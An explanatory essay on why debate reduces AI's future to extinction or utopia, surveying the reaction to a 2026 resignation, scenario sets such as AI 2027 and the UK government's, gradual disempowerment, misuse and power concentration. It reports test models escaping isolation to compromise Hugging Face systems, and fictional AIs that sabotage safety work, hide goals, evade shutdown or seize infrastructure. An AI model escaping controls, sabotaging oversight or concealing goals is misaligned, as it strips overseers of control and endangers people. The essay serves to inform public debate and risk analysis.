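# Why public debates reduce AI's future to two outcomes, and what that leaves out

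## What it means to reduce AI's future to two outcomes

Two-outcome framing presents the future of artificial intelligence (AI) as a choice between one good result and one catastrophic result. In the usual version, AI either ends disease and poverty or kills everyone. In communication research, a frame is a way of presenting an issue that makes some features prominent and leaves others out. The two-outcome frame leaves out any future that fits neither description, such as one in which people lose control of AI but survive, or one in which most people grow richer but many lose their livelihoods.

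Much of the talk of catastrophe concerns superintelligence, which *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) defines as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. Written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns against building superintelligence, it argues that human extinction is the expected result if researchers build it with anything like today's methods. A month later, two of its writers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, made the claim the title of a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Representative Brad Sherman held up the book in the chambers of Congress, according to an anniversary post of the same name (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026).

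The title names one of two outcomes and leaves the reader to infer the other. Bensinger and colleagues at the institute write only that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe, so the alternative they offer is not paradise. A claim framed this narrowly can still be true, and if their argument is sound, extinction is the outcome to plan around.

Discussions of these futures also use four other terms. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Takeover means that AI systems seize control against human wishes. Gradual disempowerment means that people slowly lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, without any seizure of control. Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to cause serious harm, for example through cyberattacks or weapons.

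Actual usage is looser than this. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, uses "x-risk" only for extinction by AI. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, complains that people use "existential risk" to mean very different things. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) calls "doom" a catch-all and lists under it attackers with AI-designed weapons, systems that resist shutdown, and AI that improves itself faster than anyone can follow.

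### The statements of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had spent three years at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI working on pretraining, the first large stage of building a language model. In seven posts he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". The thread had 169 million views by 13 September, according to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). A very similar 2024 resignation post by Jan Leike of OpenAI drew 6.1 million, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

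Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon the same night. (Alignment is the problem of making an AI's behavior and goals match what people want.) In a reply printed in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he agreed that AI "could kill all humans", said he personally thought this more than 10% likely within the next decade, and conceded that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, described a belief among AI developers that their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)".

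The original statements contain a claim about what AI developers believe, one man's estimate with a time limit, and a parenthesis that widens the outcome beyond extinction. All three were easy to lose in news coverage. The Axios headline gives no number or date, though the article quotes Coxon and Hubinger accurately and adds that nobody is warning of an imminent threat. The quotation in the headline of Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* combines two people's statements. Its wording is close to Coxon's, but his deadline was at most a little over four years away, and the ten years are Hubinger's. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quoted Marks as far as "human extinction" and left out the parenthesis that followed.

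Coverage of people who joined in later shows the same slippage. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who was then joining OpenAI's board. Christiano had written of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" and warned that most people could die. That horrifying outcome would still leave survivors, and it is closer to takeover than to extinction. Outlets also describe an older estimate, the 10% to 20% given by the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, in different ways. Axios calls it the chance of human extinction, while Lichtenberg's article calls it the odds of "AI-driven catastrophe".

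The writer Cal Newport went furthest, with a headline that accused Anthropic of threatening to kill billions of people. A threat states an intention, and Hubinger had only stated a fear. In the headline's defense, Anthropic keeps building what its own staff fear, but critics can object to that conduct without claiming that the company made a threat.

Other outlets condensed the story without narrowing it to extinction. Huamani (2026), reporting for the Associated Press, opened with irresponsible development and a technology that might escape human control. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) carried the same opening under a headline that mentions no particular outcome. It would take a systematic count of many articles, rather than a handful of headlines, to show how the press as a whole behaves.

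eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports at third hand that Coxon later added a qualification, telling CNN that current AI is not yet a threat to civilization. He worries about how fast the technology is improving and about the more autonomous systems that may follow.

### Outcome, probability, response

In his reply, Hubinger separated the outcome, its probability and the response to it, which many retellings merged. The outcome is a state of the world in which AI has killed all humans. He puts its probability above 10% within ten years. The response is what anyone should do about it, and on this he admitted only that his employer has no plan yet.

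People can agree on any one of these and differ on the others. Lambert and Hubinger, for example, agree on what the words mean but disagree about the probability of extinction. Lambert considers complete extinction so unlikely that it isn't worth discussing, though he thinks AI-caused disasters, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, deserve debate. He credits Hubinger with at least being clear.

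People who gave roughly similar probabilities responded differently. Coxon quit, while Hubinger and Marks stayed. Marks stayed in the hope that his safety research lowers the chance of such outcomes, and he signed a public letter about slowing down. Paddo recounts that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, then published a plan to keep building. The widest gap was clearly over what to do. Paddo goes a little far in concluding that the dispute was never about the facts, since Amodei's reply leaves room for some disagreement about them. A commentary in Fortune (2026) complained that Coxon's main call to action was an appeal to fellow researchers and that he did not set out what lawmakers should do.

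A probability can bear on a response without choosing one. Gowers admits that he does not know how worried to be. He joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety all the same, and his reasoning is a short multiplication. With a little over eight billion people alive, cutting the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point saves more than eight million lives in expectation:

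0.001 × 8.2 billion ≈ 8.2 million

The sum gives a reason to act if the action changes the probability. It does not show whether the action should be mathematics, a treaty or a ban. Gowers reports that the institute's founder expects a treaty to do far more.

Any single probability also divides the future in two, so an estimate can become a two-outcome frame without anyone intending it. If extinction within a decade has a 10% chance, the remaining 90% covers every other outcome, good or bad: takeover with survivors, a lasting dictatorship, large gains for some people and ruin for others, a quiet and prosperous century, and extinction after that decade. In 2025, Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, a remark Axios set beside the extinction figures. Readers may infer a 75% chance that things go well, and may also take "badly" to mean extinction, but the quoted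 words support neither reading.

Speakers and listeners can also interpret the same number differently. Axios explains that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside hear it as they would hear a one-in-ten chance that an aircraft will crash. Their reading is reasonable, because someone deciding whether to board has to act on the number wherever it came from.

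### Four pairs that people run together

Strictly, the two-outcome framing is "utopia or extinction." Three other pairs often appear alongside it but are about different things. "Safety or innovation" and "stop or race" are about policy, while "present harms or future catastrophe" is about which harms get attention. Someone can fear extinction without wanting to halt development, opposing innovation or neglecting present harms, though it is easy to sort all four pairs into two camps. Several of the people who spoke up in September 2026 did not fit those camps, and how many people do is an empirical question.

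The choice between safety and innovation is about how much progress a society gives up for a given amount of protection. Executives at both companies deny that the two inherently conflict. Nolan reports that they argue more powerful models usually follow users' intentions better, though they can do more damage when they don't. The executives also hope that stronger models will find ways to make later ones safe. Both companies have products to sell and were preparing to sell shares, which is a reason to test their claim rigorously but doesn't show that it is false.

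The choice between stopping and racing is about the pace of AI development. Axios described it as a choice between slowing down and risking falling behind, or pressing ahead and risking losing control. Some people do hold positions at or near "stop". The Center for AI Safety reported in 2025 that 50,000 people had signed an open letter for a moratorium on superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban in September 2026. But much of the debate that summer was about positions in between. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies (Nolan reports more than 1,300) asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, favored voluntary slowdowns together with binding rules for all companies. The companies themselves did some of both at once. Each took steps to pause training while it investigated incidents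 in which its models had acted without authorization, and on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

The two policy pairs differ most clearly in the theory that Coxon attributed to his former colleagues. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first", because they believe no rival would act as responsibly. On that view, racing is the safety policy. Coxon thought the theory reckless, and it may well be wrong, but nobody can state it if "safety" and "stop" mean the same thing.

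The last pair, present harms or future catastrophe, is about which problem deserves time, money and press coverage, and the two compete because all three are limited. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Peter Hall interviewed specialists who would start with what has already happened. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told him that the incidents so far have generally been security incidents, and that better security practice may be a more attainable place to start. Dinaburg declined to predict the future and acknowledged that alignment looks much harder than his own work.

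But the two sides were looking at the same events. In July, OpenAI models being tested got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of the systems at Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Coxon named the breach as one of his reasons for speaking out. He saw it as an early sign of catastrophe, while the security specialists saw a faster version of an old problem. Tighter oversight of such tests would address part of both concerns. Other present grievances overlap less with the fear of extinction. Reducing that risk would not lower power bills, for example, which Axios lists with jobs and data centers among the reasons Americans were already souring on AI.

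### Who has to decide what

A pollster has to decide whether respondents can answer only "good" or "bad" or can also choose "both" or "don't know", and whether a question about extinction is really about regulation. A reporter with a dozen words for a headline has to decide which outcome to name, whether to include who made the estimate and the date by which the outcome is expected, and which of these details can wait until the second paragraph.

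Campaigners have to choose which outcome to put first and whether to attach a demand to it, which Coxon largely did not do. Legislative staff need a definition that a court can apply. Preventing superintelligence and stopping criminals from using existing models to attack hospitals require different laws, so staff must decide which outcome a bill is meant to address before they argue about how strict it should be. A reader who sees "10%" in a news story has to work out what it is 10% of, by when and according to whom, and what the other 90% might include.

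## Listing the possible outcomes: how published scenario sets divide the future

Governments, think tanks and a few bloggers have tried to describe the other 90% of a one-in-ten estimate. They publish scenario sets, which are groups of possible futures meant to be considered together. The method is much older than the current argument about AI. *The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, draws on Shell's energy scenarios, a RAND study of emerging technology and the pathways that climate scientists use. Unlike a forecast, a scenario need only seem plausible enough to its author to be worth preparing for.

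### How to build a set

A scenario set needs a date, because progress that looks slow in 2030 may have changed everything by 2060. *Five Worlds of AI* (2023), by the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak, sets no date, so the people who later turned its worlds into forecasting questions had to supply one. Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024), which has drawn 245 forecasters, closes at the end of 2049. Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* runs until 2150, because its author thought 2050 might be too early for a correct answer.

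Then the builder chooses the uncertainties, meaning the factors that matter a great deal and that nobody can predict well. Britain's Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, describes the procedure in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). For its first set, which it prepared for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, it consulted more than 70 experts and settled on five factors: how capable AI becomes, who controls it and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. The team gave each factor two plausible extremes for 2030, which makes 32 combinations:

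2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32

Thirty-two scenarios are too many to plan with, and some of the combinations make no sense. The team therefore checked each extreme against the extremes of the other factors. There are 40 such pairs. Rejecting one as incoherent removes eight combinations, because each of the three remaining factors could go either way. Thirteen combinations remained. Experts then voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative, and these became the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025).

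The vote favored scenarios that contrasted with each other, so the mix of good and bad ones is not evidence of how likely each kind of future is. Counting four alarming scenarios out of five does not mean that an alarming future is 80% likely.

The builder of a scenario set also has to decide whether to describe paths, which are courses of events, or end states, which are the world on a chosen date. Mixing the two causes trouble because a path such as "slow progress" could lead to almost any end state, and several paths could lead to an end state such as "extinction". The British office describes the world of 2030 and adds a short outlook to 2040, so its scenarios are mostly end states.

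The British team then scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on each factor and wrote a narrative around the scores. "AI 'Wild West'" got 3 for capability, 5 for access, 2 for safety, 3 for use and 2 for cooperation. In it, many different actors, including authoritarian states, run moderately capable systems, and the number of tools made for malicious use grows.

Finally, the builder checks for gaps and overlaps. The British Government Office for Science made its scenarios overlap on purpose, and it expects the real future to contain elements of all of them. That works for planning, but it makes it harder to assign probabilities, which add up to 100% only if the scenarios exclude one another. The office also acknowledges a gap. In its newer scenarios, it generally assumed that firms and people adopt AI more as it gets more capable, so it left out a future in which AI is very capable but hardly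 anyone uses it.

The biggest gap in the first British set was deliberate. Officials wanted to test policies against the scenarios, so the team left out any new action by the UK government. It also left out every largely benign future, because most of the experts thought good outcomes would require such action. A positive future appears only as a separate sketch. The office reports that when researchers took the five scenarios to members of the public, people found the risks easier to imagine than the opportunities. That may be how people think about AI in general, but it may also be because they had just read five scenarios chosen for their problems.

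### What each set can and cannot show

Aaronson and Barak sort futures by consequence. Either AI fizzles or it doesn't. If it doesn't, civilization either continues in recognizable form or it doesn't, and each of those branches has a good and a bad version. Manifold gives short definitions of the resulting five worlds:

- AI-Fizzle: AI doesn't have a huge impact.
- Futurama: AI brings great advances and civilization recognizably continues.
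- AI-Dystopia: AI does great harm and civilization recognizably continues.
- Singularia: autonomous AIs act as "benevolent gods".
- Paperclipalypse: AI causes human extinction or something similar.

Removing the first three worlds leaves the two-outcome framing. Even the full list offers only a choice between great advances and great harm, so a future that enriches some people and ruins others has no obvious place in it. Aaronson and Barak sought extreme cases and didn't try to be exhaustive. They modeled their list on a 1995 paper by Russell Impagliazzo, whose five worlds are possible answers to an open problem about computation. One of Impagliazzo's worlds is already the true one, whether or not anyone knows which. Aaronson and Barak point out that AI is different, since humanity could move from one of their worlds to another.

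Their categories have remained useful for describing possible futures, but are less useful for determining which one has occurred. Manifold will settle its question by asking its moderators for their opinions, which suggests that an objective test for "dystopia" would be hard to write.

Other authors vary only the pace of progress. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), describes four cases. If progress stalls, AI in 2030 is about as capable as it was in late 2025. It quickly finishes tasks that take people hours, but it is unreliable and needs a lot of help. If progress slows, it handles well-defined tasks that take hours or days. If progress continues, it does digital professional work that might take a person a month. If progress accelerates, it matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks generally. Each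 case has two variants, such as "Forgetful AI" and "Digital-Only AI". Hobbs and colleagues found too little evidence to rule out any of the four cases and declined to give probabilities.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, likewise divides AI progress into slow, moderate and rapid. Sets like these are useful for asking what AI will be able to do. They can't show who gains, who loses or who ends up in charge, because their scenarios don't differ on those questions.

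Adding a second axis changes which outcomes a set of scenarios includes. The World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs by 2030* (2026) crosses the advance of AI with the readiness of the workforce to get four futures for employment. These suit an employer, but none of them includes an AI takeover. The Centre for Future Generations crosses the speed of progress with how centralized AI development is, so its scenarios highlight concentration of power.

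*A Medium Scenario* (2025) sorts futures by the size of AI's effects. In "low" futures, new AI changes little. In "medium" futures, it has large effects but falls short of superintelligence. "High" futures include dystopia, utopia and extinction. Both outcomes in the usual debate fall into the "high" category, so the debate leaves out low and medium futures.

The British office published the newest official set of scenarios in June 2026 to replace its earlier one. The new set treats job losses and adoption as separate uncertainties, making six in total, and groups its five scenarios under three speeds of progress.

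In "Slow Burn", progress slows and AI disrupts less than people expected. AI is just as weak in "Open Frontier", but anyone can download and modify it. Criminals and hostile states exploit this, and occasionally a system escapes its operators' control, gathers resources and evades shutdown. Loss of control and misuse therefore don't require fast progress, though people often associate them with it.

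The two middle cases, "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", have the same capability score, 3 out of 5, so knowing how capable AI has become isn't enough to tell them apart. In the first, people stay involved in most tasks, firms mainly use AI to produce more, and unemployment stays stable. In the second, two American companies dominate, firms automate most of the work that people can do remotely, and only half of the workers who lose their jobs find new ones.

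In "Take-Off", the extreme case, AI produces decades of scientific progress within years and the economy booms, while the leading system hides its goals and gains control of critical infrastructure. The benefits and dangers occur together, and the scenario stops before the outcome is known.

The changes since 2023 show how quickly such a set becomes outdated. The office renamed "AI Disappoints" because it now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively. Even its lowest capability score represents AI substantially better than what existed in 2026. Four months earlier, using evidence up to October 2025, Hobbs and colleagues still thought AI could plausibly plateau at roughly its existing level. The office also merged two of its alarming cases and added "Augmented Growth" to balance risks with opportunities, so the newer set includes a fairly good future.

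The table compares five sets. "Yes" means the outcome is central to at least one case, "Partly" means a case raises it as a danger or leaves it open, and a dash means no case centers on it.

| Set | Takeover | Gradual disempowerment | Misuse | Concentration of power | Mixed outcome | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson and Barak, 2023 | Yes | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Government Office for Science, first set | Partly | – | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
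| AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | – |
| Hobbs and colleagues, 2026 | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Government Office for Science, 2026 set | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Gradual disempowerment is the only column without a "yes". The 2026 British set comes closest with its "Transformation Economy" scenario, in which managers keep the final say over strategy but overrule their AI systems less and less often.

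### Two cases, three cases or more

As a rule of thumb, scenario planners expect readers to take a set of two scenarios for the good one and the bad one. They also expect readers to treat the middle scenario in a set of three as the forecast, which defeats the purpose of writing three.

Both claims rest mostly on what practitioners say they have seen in workshops, which is weak evidence. Shopping experiments give the second claim some indirect support, since buyers often favor the middle option of three, but choosing a product is different from judging which future is most likely. Settling either claim would take an experiment in which researchers randomly assign groups to read two, three or four versions of the same futures and then ask them what they expect.

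The published sets suggest that the content of the scenarios matters at least as much as their number. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes hopeful thinking about technology, published two AI futures in its AI Pathways project. It presents both as plausible and gives each its own tensions and trade-offs, so neither is simply the bad one. In sets with a middle scenario, a label such as "moderate" invites people to choose it. The 2026 British set also has a middle speed of progress, but the two scenarios that share it differ so much that nobody can choose "the middle" without deciding what happens to jobs. The OECD paper and the World Economic Forum each use four scenarios, so neither set has a middle one.

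### *AI 2027* and its two endings

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. In September 2027 an older model finds signs that the newest one, Agent-4, is sabotaging safety work, and in October a whistleblower leaks a memo about the findings. The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues as before and humanity dies. In the "slowdown" ending, it builds systems that researchers can inspect more easily, and in April 2028 it reaches superintelligence with an AI aligned with its makers.

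The authors wrote the race ending first and hadn't planned to pair it with another. They worked forward one period at a time without aiming at a particular conclusion, then threw out that draft and started again to produce the race ending. They say they added the other branch because they also wanted to show a more hopeful way for things to end from roughly the same premises.

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is the more hopeful of the two, but it is far from utopian. Poverty disappears and medicine leaps ahead, but inequality soars, and a committee that includes the President and several of his allies controls the AIs. The story then splits again into two untitled branches, which *AI 2027* calls plausible. The committee may surrender its power to Congress and eventually the public, or it may end democracy and probably rule indefinitely. *AI 2027* therefore has two endings but three end states: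 extinction, a lasting oligarchy and a rich democracy.

They also describe the story as one of many possible futures. They think its period of fastest progress, when AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing everyone at everything, could plausibly run about five times slower or faster. They planned to award thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. They endorse neither ending as a course of action, call the slowdown ending's technical assumptions optimistic, and urge companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI to write ten pages on their goals.

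Much of this did not reach readers. Semafor summarized the prediction for unchecked progress as "Humanity doesn't make it". Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) describes a narrative that ends with AI agents capable of taking control from humanity. Someone who read only these introductions wouldn't learn that a second ending exists, though neither summary is false, and Semafor's condition that progress goes unchecked points to the "race" ending.

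*Thoughts on AI 2027*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, praises the scenario but describes the race ending as the only realistic path and the slowdown ending as full of "wildly optimistic miracles". This disagreement is about plausibility, so a longer list of endings wouldn't have resolved it.

In *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote much of the prose of *AI 2027*, summarizes the likely outcome it portrays as "oligarchy or extinction". He still names two outcomes, but both are bad, and he leaves out the rich democracy. The outside readers tended to keep the catastrophe and drop or dismiss the alternative, while Alexander kept the darker version of each ending. These reactions don't fit the rule about good and bad pairs very well, though there are too few of them to show how most readers took the scenario.

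The early part of the story can now be checked against events. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo found that quantitative measures had progressed at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) shows that the scenario's authors moved their expected dates for a superhuman programmer later during 2025, and that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier again at the start of 2026. An outside scorecard, the *AI 2027 Tracker*, rates 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, four as behind, and the rest as still emerging or not yet testable. That is a respectable record for the early path, but it doesn't show which ending is likelier, because the story doesn't split until autumn 2027.

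The AI Futures Project then moved from prediction to advice. Its *AI 2040*, released in July 2026, recommends a course in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* says it works through events step by step to avoid relying on abstractions "like doom or utopia". In an interview that month, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo also discussed the most likely alternatives to that plan, some good and some disastrous. By the time he testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, he had a recommended future as well as the two he had predicted.

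### A working list of outcomes

No published set covers everything that a pollster, reporter or legislator might need to name. Combining them gives seven outcomes, each to be judged at a stated date:

1. Slow progress: AI has improved little or changed little, and its effects are those of an ordinary useful technology.
2. Broad benefit: AI has brought large gains, most people share in them, and people still decide how to use it or have freely chosen to delegate.
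3. Mixed outcome: large gains and large losses have come together, often to different people.
4. Misuse: people have used AI to do serious harm on purpose.
5. Concentration of power: a small group has used AI to gain lasting control over everyone else.
6. Gradual disempowerment: people have slowly lost their influence to AI.
7. Takeover: AI systems have seized control.

Extinction isn't numbered separately because more than one outcome on the list could lead to it. Takeover might kill everyone or leave survivors, and so might misuse on a large enough scale. Anyone who uses the list should state how many people die as well as which outcome occurs, or a warning like Christiano's will be misread as a prediction of extinction.

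The words about delegation in the second item determine how to classify futures in which AIs hold power and people do well. In Singularia, the AIs are in charge and people flourish. Alexander explains that in *AI 2040*, governments that have become very certain of their AIs give them the final say over nuclear weapons but keep control of day-to-day policy. Such an arrangement counts as broad benefit if people agreed to it and it served them well, but as takeover if the AIs imposed it, even if life is pleasant.

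Some of these outcomes can happen together. "Open Frontier" combines slow progress with misuse, and "Take-Off" describes a mixed outcome that may be turning into a takeover. A reporter can name both outcomes, but a forecaster who wants percentages that add up to 100 needs a rule for such cases. One possible rule is to count each future once, under the outcome that most shapes people's lives on the chosen date.

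## The outcomes most often left out

The usual debate covers only two of the seven outcomes in the working list, broad benefit and takeover, and it tends to equate takeover with extinction. The evidence for the other five is uneven. For example, researchers have run a randomized trial on one kind of misuse, whereas the case for gradual disempowerment is mainly an argument about incentives.

### Gradual disempowerment

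Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) state this idea most fully in *Gradual Disempowerment*. In their account, markets, cultures and states serve people fairly well, though nothing guarantees that they will. People keep these institutions serving them partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence may matter more than voting, and that people underrate it because nobody has ever lived without it.

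If AI does the work more cheaply, the argument goes, institutions lose a reason to keep people productive and content, and they may drift away from what people want. Where institutions already reward something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did. Trouble in one institution then spreads to others, since money and political influence can each be used to gain the other. In the end people can't command resources or affect decisions, and in the worst case they can't feed themselves. All of this can happen without any AI planning it, and each system may be doing just what its owner asked.

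Wages are the link that matters in the economy. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and most people can spend because someone pays them to work. Firms will replace workers if rivals that do so have lower costs, and an employer can copy an AI system but has to train each person. Expectations speed this up, because if students think a profession is about to disappear, fewer of them train for it, which gives employers more reason to automate. In one simple model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so early wage growth would not refute the argument.

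They also describe labor's share of US income, about 60%, as remarkably stable for over a century. That overstates its stability, since *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) uses an official US series that has fallen by about 19% from its 1960 peak. So the link between work and income can weaken without advanced AI. Elections and courts survived this change, which suggests that a moderate decline isn't enough to set off the whole process.

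Ideas have needed people to hold them, which has been a safeguard in culture because a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and eventually consume most culture would weaken that safeguard. For the state, Kulveit and colleagues point to countries that live on oil revenue, where governments depend less on taxing citizens and so have less need of their agreement. A government funded by taxes on AI companies could end up in the same position. If it also automated its police and army, it would no longer employ people there who might refuse an order.

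The obvious remedy, taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, would prevent poverty but leave citizens dependent on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden", and it is probably their most original point.

They distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the relative kind, people stay comfortable or even get richer while their share of decisions shrinks. They compare this to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America, many of whose artists are producing remarkable work while their cultures remain marginal within modern states. In the absolute kind, people can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

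Direct evidence is scarce. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with *Gradual Disempowerment*, comes closest to measuring the problem. It used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that could lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't their own, or take actions they would not have chosen. Severe cases of the most common kind, distorted beliefs, turned up in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, and users gave those conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

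The ratings matter most for the larger argument because they suggest that people may hand over judgment willingly and enjoy it. The rise is harder to interpret, since the kind of user who sends feedback may have changed. The study mostly measured the potential for harm, though it also found users who had sent messages written by Claude and regretted it. It looked at individuals, and chat transcripts can't show whether governments will stop needing taxpayers.

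The most detailed criticism is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes that accepts much of the paper but not its conclusion. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if wages vanish, income goes to the owners of capital, who are people, so most of humanity might lose its influence while a small elite keeps its own. It also argues that a few dozen presidents and chief executives would be unlikely to let themselves lose power if truthful AI advisers were warning them. It estimates that everyone losing power despite the technical problem of alignment being solved is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It adds that handing decisions to a well-aligned AI might be wise, and that a slow problem leaves time to respond.

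Kulveit replied that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it, so the owners' safety depends on the institution whose reliability is in doubt. Formal power can also stop giving its holder real control. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how the government spends it. Kulveit expects a government's AI systems to serve the government as an institution, rather than whoever nominally runs it.

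Another commenter pointed out that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way with those examples in mind. That history fits a violent takeover better than a slow drift, which weakens Kulveit's analogy considerably. But it doesn't settle the two sides' real disagreement, which is whether an AI built to serve a ministry would obey the minister.

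Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on different grounds. In his view, gradual scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the strikes, political movements and stubbornness that have redirected earlier technologies. He also expects fear of advanced AI to cause upheaval before the technology arrives. Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this, arguing that companies enriched by AI would use their money to influence policy and public opinion, so resistance might fail. But they don't estimate how strong the resistance would be, and Jedlička is right that the outcome depends on it. The response to Coxon's resignation shows that people can react to AI before it has replaced them, although they were reacting to the prospect of sudden death.

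Relative disempowerment is hard to classify as either paradise or extinction because it resembles both. Living standards could be like those in the good future, while people's control over decisions is like that in the bad one. It may also not happen on any particular day, which makes it awkward to put in a headline or a forecasting question.

### Misuse

Misuse and takeover are separate dangers. An AI that always obeyed its user would never seize power on its own account, but it would be a better tool for a criminal. Research that makes models more obedient can therefore reduce the risk of takeover while leaving the risk of misuse unchanged or making it worse.

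AI misuse can cause a disaster only if someone intends one and lacks something that AI can supply, such as skill, time or accomplices. The attack must also work and get past the people whose job is to stop it. Evidence about one of these conditions is little help in judging the others. For example, a model that scores well on a biology exam may still be of little use to someone with no laboratory experience.

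The best test of the skill step in biology is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026), a randomized trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. This is stronger evidence than exam scores because participants had to do the physical work. However, the trial can't exclude a modest benefit, didn't cover trained biologists, and used models from mid-2025. It gives good reason to doubt that those models turned beginners into capable biologists, but only weak reason to assume the same of models from late 2026.

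In computer security, the evidence points the other way. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of a leap in its hacking ability. According to *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post Mythos*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Britain's AI Security Institute found that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks, and could find and exploit software flaws by itself. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* Epoch found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but couldn't establish a clear practical gain in finding them.

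Models that can hack won't necessarily cause damage, however, and defenders can use them too. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos to organizations including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase so they could repair their systems before attackers had anything comparable. On 9 June the company released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Whether repairs stay ahead of attacks probably matters more than any score on a hacking test.

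Skeptics can point to a poor record of prediction. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) note that many people expected AI to manipulate elections, but that this had not happened. They also mention harms that surprised most observers, including delusions encouraged by flattering chatbots. So forecasters have erred in both directions. One failed prediction about elections is weak evidence about attacks on hospitals, where the obstacles are different.

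Reducing AI's future to two outcomes hides misuse in two ways. The phrase "AI kills everyone" leaves out the people who might use AI to kill. The framing also covers only harm on the scale of a civilization. Most misuse would be far smaller than that but could still do serious harm, such as leaving a city without its hospital records for a month.

### Concentration of power

Limiting access to a few organizations, as Glasswing did, reduces the risk of misuse by criminals but benefits whoever controls access. The forum post on Mythos accepts that Anthropic behaved responsibly but objects that a private company was deciding which infrastructure deserved protection, with no agreed rules for the choice.

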